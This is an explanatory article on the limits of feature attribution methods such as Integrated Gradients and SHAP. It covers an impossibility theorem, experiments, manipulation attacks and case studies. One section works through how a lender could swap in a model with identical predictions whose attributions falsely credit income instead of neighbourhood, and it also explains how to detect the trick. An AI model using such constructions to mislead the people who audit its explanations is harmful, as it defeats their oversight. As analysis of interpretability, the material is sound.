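*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves that using an attribution to infer what would happen if a feature changed a little can be no better than guessing. Many people make this inference when, for example, they see a large positive attribution for income and conclude that more income would raise the score.

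We can see why in a model with one feature, where the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. Any method that satisfies completeness must attribute F(2) − F(0) to that feature.

| Model | F(0) | F(2) | Attribution | If x rises slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output stays the same |
| max(3 − 1.5x, x/2) | 3 | 1 | −2 | Output rises |

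The first three models have the same attribution but respond differently to a change. The first and last are identical for every x above 1.5, yet their attributions have opposite signs.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. "Linear" here has a weaker meaning than in the linearity axiom: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature must get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley and SHAP all qualify. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

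- The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. With a distribution of baselines, some of them must lie outside it.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

A user who sees only the attributions may use any rule, including a random one, to decide whether the model's output rises or falls. Bilodeau and colleagues judge a rule by its lowest probability of being right among models whose output rises and its lowest among models whose output falls. By the second assumption, there is always a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution, like the first two in the table. If the rule answers "falls" with probability p for that attribution, it is right about the falling model with probability p and about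 the rising one with probability 1 − p. The two lowest probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, and a coin toss that ignores the model also achieves a sum of 1.

The same argument applies to whether the output responds to a feature at all. Plain gradients do better here because, if the neighbourhood is small enough, the gradient at the input reliably separates models that respond noticeably from those that barely respond.

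A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average over simple models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs in at least a quarter of these models. Their stated condition is that the average of xⁿ over the baselines lies between 1/2 and 1, but the result also needs a condition on the average of x. It holds if the baselines average zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, which meets the stated condition, the signs differ in only about 2% of the models.

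### Experiments and replies

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They chose 20 test examples and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output responded unusually strongly to the feature.

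Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. This is not surprising, since each image feature was a single pixel, which rarely affects the output much.

The first task also put Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage. The task's rule was that raising a feature would help if the feature's attribution was above some threshold. But the sign of an attribution also depends on whether the feature is above or below its baseline value. For the model F = x with baseline 0 and input −1, the slope is 1 but the attribution is −1, so the sign is wrong even though the model is linear. This problem may explain why the baseline of minimum values generally did better than the baseline of averages, because no feature can be below its minimum. Dividing each attribution by the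 feature's change from its baseline would correct the sign. The theorem would still apply, because all three models in the table with an attribution of 1 also have the same average slope.

One reply is that Integrated Gradients was never meant to answer this question. In the first three models of the table, the output has risen by 1 from the baseline, and an attribution of 1 correctly accounts for that rise. The Lorenz-63 results support this reply. The theorem limits what a user can infer from the attribution methods it covers, but those methods do satisfy their axioms. Sarpong and Commey therefore misread the theorem when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

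Another reply is that the theorem assumes the model could be any function in a rich class, whereas training might produce only well-behaved ones, for which attributions could still be informative in practice. This is possible, but someone would have to identify the extra structure and show that the model in question has it. The experiments, despite their weaknesses, give no reason to assume that it does.

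Neither reply justifies the common inference that a feature with an attribution near zero has no effect, because a feature's effects can cancel between the baseline and the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival measure.

They recommend defining the question first and then running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's response to a ten-pixel watermark with a probability above 90% and never give a false alarm, if the model's output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works only for narrow questions. Testing whether a higher income would help the applicant takes only a few runs.

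### Changing the attributions but not the prediction

Two 2017 papers cited in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* showed how to manipulate heatmaps, *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* and *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. According to Sarpong and Commey, later work has shown that an attacker can produce almost any heatmap while barely changing the prediction.

An attacker can change the attributions by altering either the input or the model. Altering the input works where the attributions change abruptly, as they can in ReLU networks.

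Altering the model takes advantage of the straight path, which passes through inputs that never occur in practice. Suppose a lender's model is F = x1, where x1 is a score for the applicant's neighbourhood, and it ignores income, x2. Every real applicant has x1 + x2 of at least 1.5, and the baseline is (0, 0). The lender replaces the model with

G = x1 − 4·(x1 − x2)·b(x1 + x2)

where b(s) is zero up to s = 0.5, rises evenly to 1 at s = 1, falls evenly back to zero at s = 1.5, and stays there. G gives every real applicant the same score as F. For an applicant at (1, 1), the path is (t, t), where the slopes of G are 1 − 4·b(2t) and 4·b(2t). The average of b(2t) along the path is 1/4, so the attributions are 0 for the neighbourhood and 1 for income. Under F they were 1 and 0.

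The completeness gap doesn't reveal the trick, because the attributions still add up to 1. The outputs along the path are also unchanged, since x1 − x2 is zero there. But changing the applicant's data makes the trick easy to detect. Lowering the neighbourhood score to 0.5 halves the output, while lowering income to 0.5 has no effect. Using real applicants as baselines also reveals it, because a straight line between two real applicants never enters the region where b is positive.

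These attacks matter most when the person who supplies the model wants to hide something. For a developer examining her own network, an abrupt change in the attributions may be informative. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out that physical systems near a tipping point respond strongly to small changes, so an explanation that stayed constant there could be wrong.

### Faults that attributions have exposed

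The best evidence that attributions are useful comes from cases where people could check what the attributions suggested in another way. In the 2017 chemistry model, for example, atoms with different neighbours had identical attributions. When Sundararajan and colleagues examined the architecture, they found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type had to contribute identically, whatever they were bonded to.

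The architecture confirmed the fault, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting the attributions. The symmetry axiom would also lead us to expect it, because atoms that are interchangeable in the model and have the same features must receive equal attributions. The case supports using attributions to look for faults, but it isn't evidence that Integrated Gradients is better than simpler methods, because gradient times input would have shown the same pattern.

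The other case studies of 2017 are less conclusive. In the network that grades retinal photographs, the attributions lay on lesions that a person could also see, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside. Sundararajan and colleagues inferred that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. One could test this by editing the boundary and running the network again. In the translation system, "morning" received most of the attribution for "morgen", which is reassuring, but many poor methods would give the same result. The question classifier is easier to test. If "charles" triggers the answer type yes-or-no, replacing it with another name should change the prediction.

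Lundstrom and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their traffic-light experiment, but it confirmed only that the credited neurons mattered for the heatmap.

More recent checks in weather forecasting used plain gradients instead of Integrated Gradients. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* reports that Vonich and Hakim (2026) used the gradients of GraphCast, a neural weather model, to correct the initial conditions of its forecasts, which reduced ten-day forecast errors by 86%. Tian and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast's gradients with those of a conventional physical model and found that GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten and showed a spurious response at the point where they had changed the input. The gradients were numerically exact, so these errors came from the network. Integrated Gradients averages the same kind of gradients along a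 path, so its attributions could include such errors, and an analyst without a physical model for comparison could not easily notice them.
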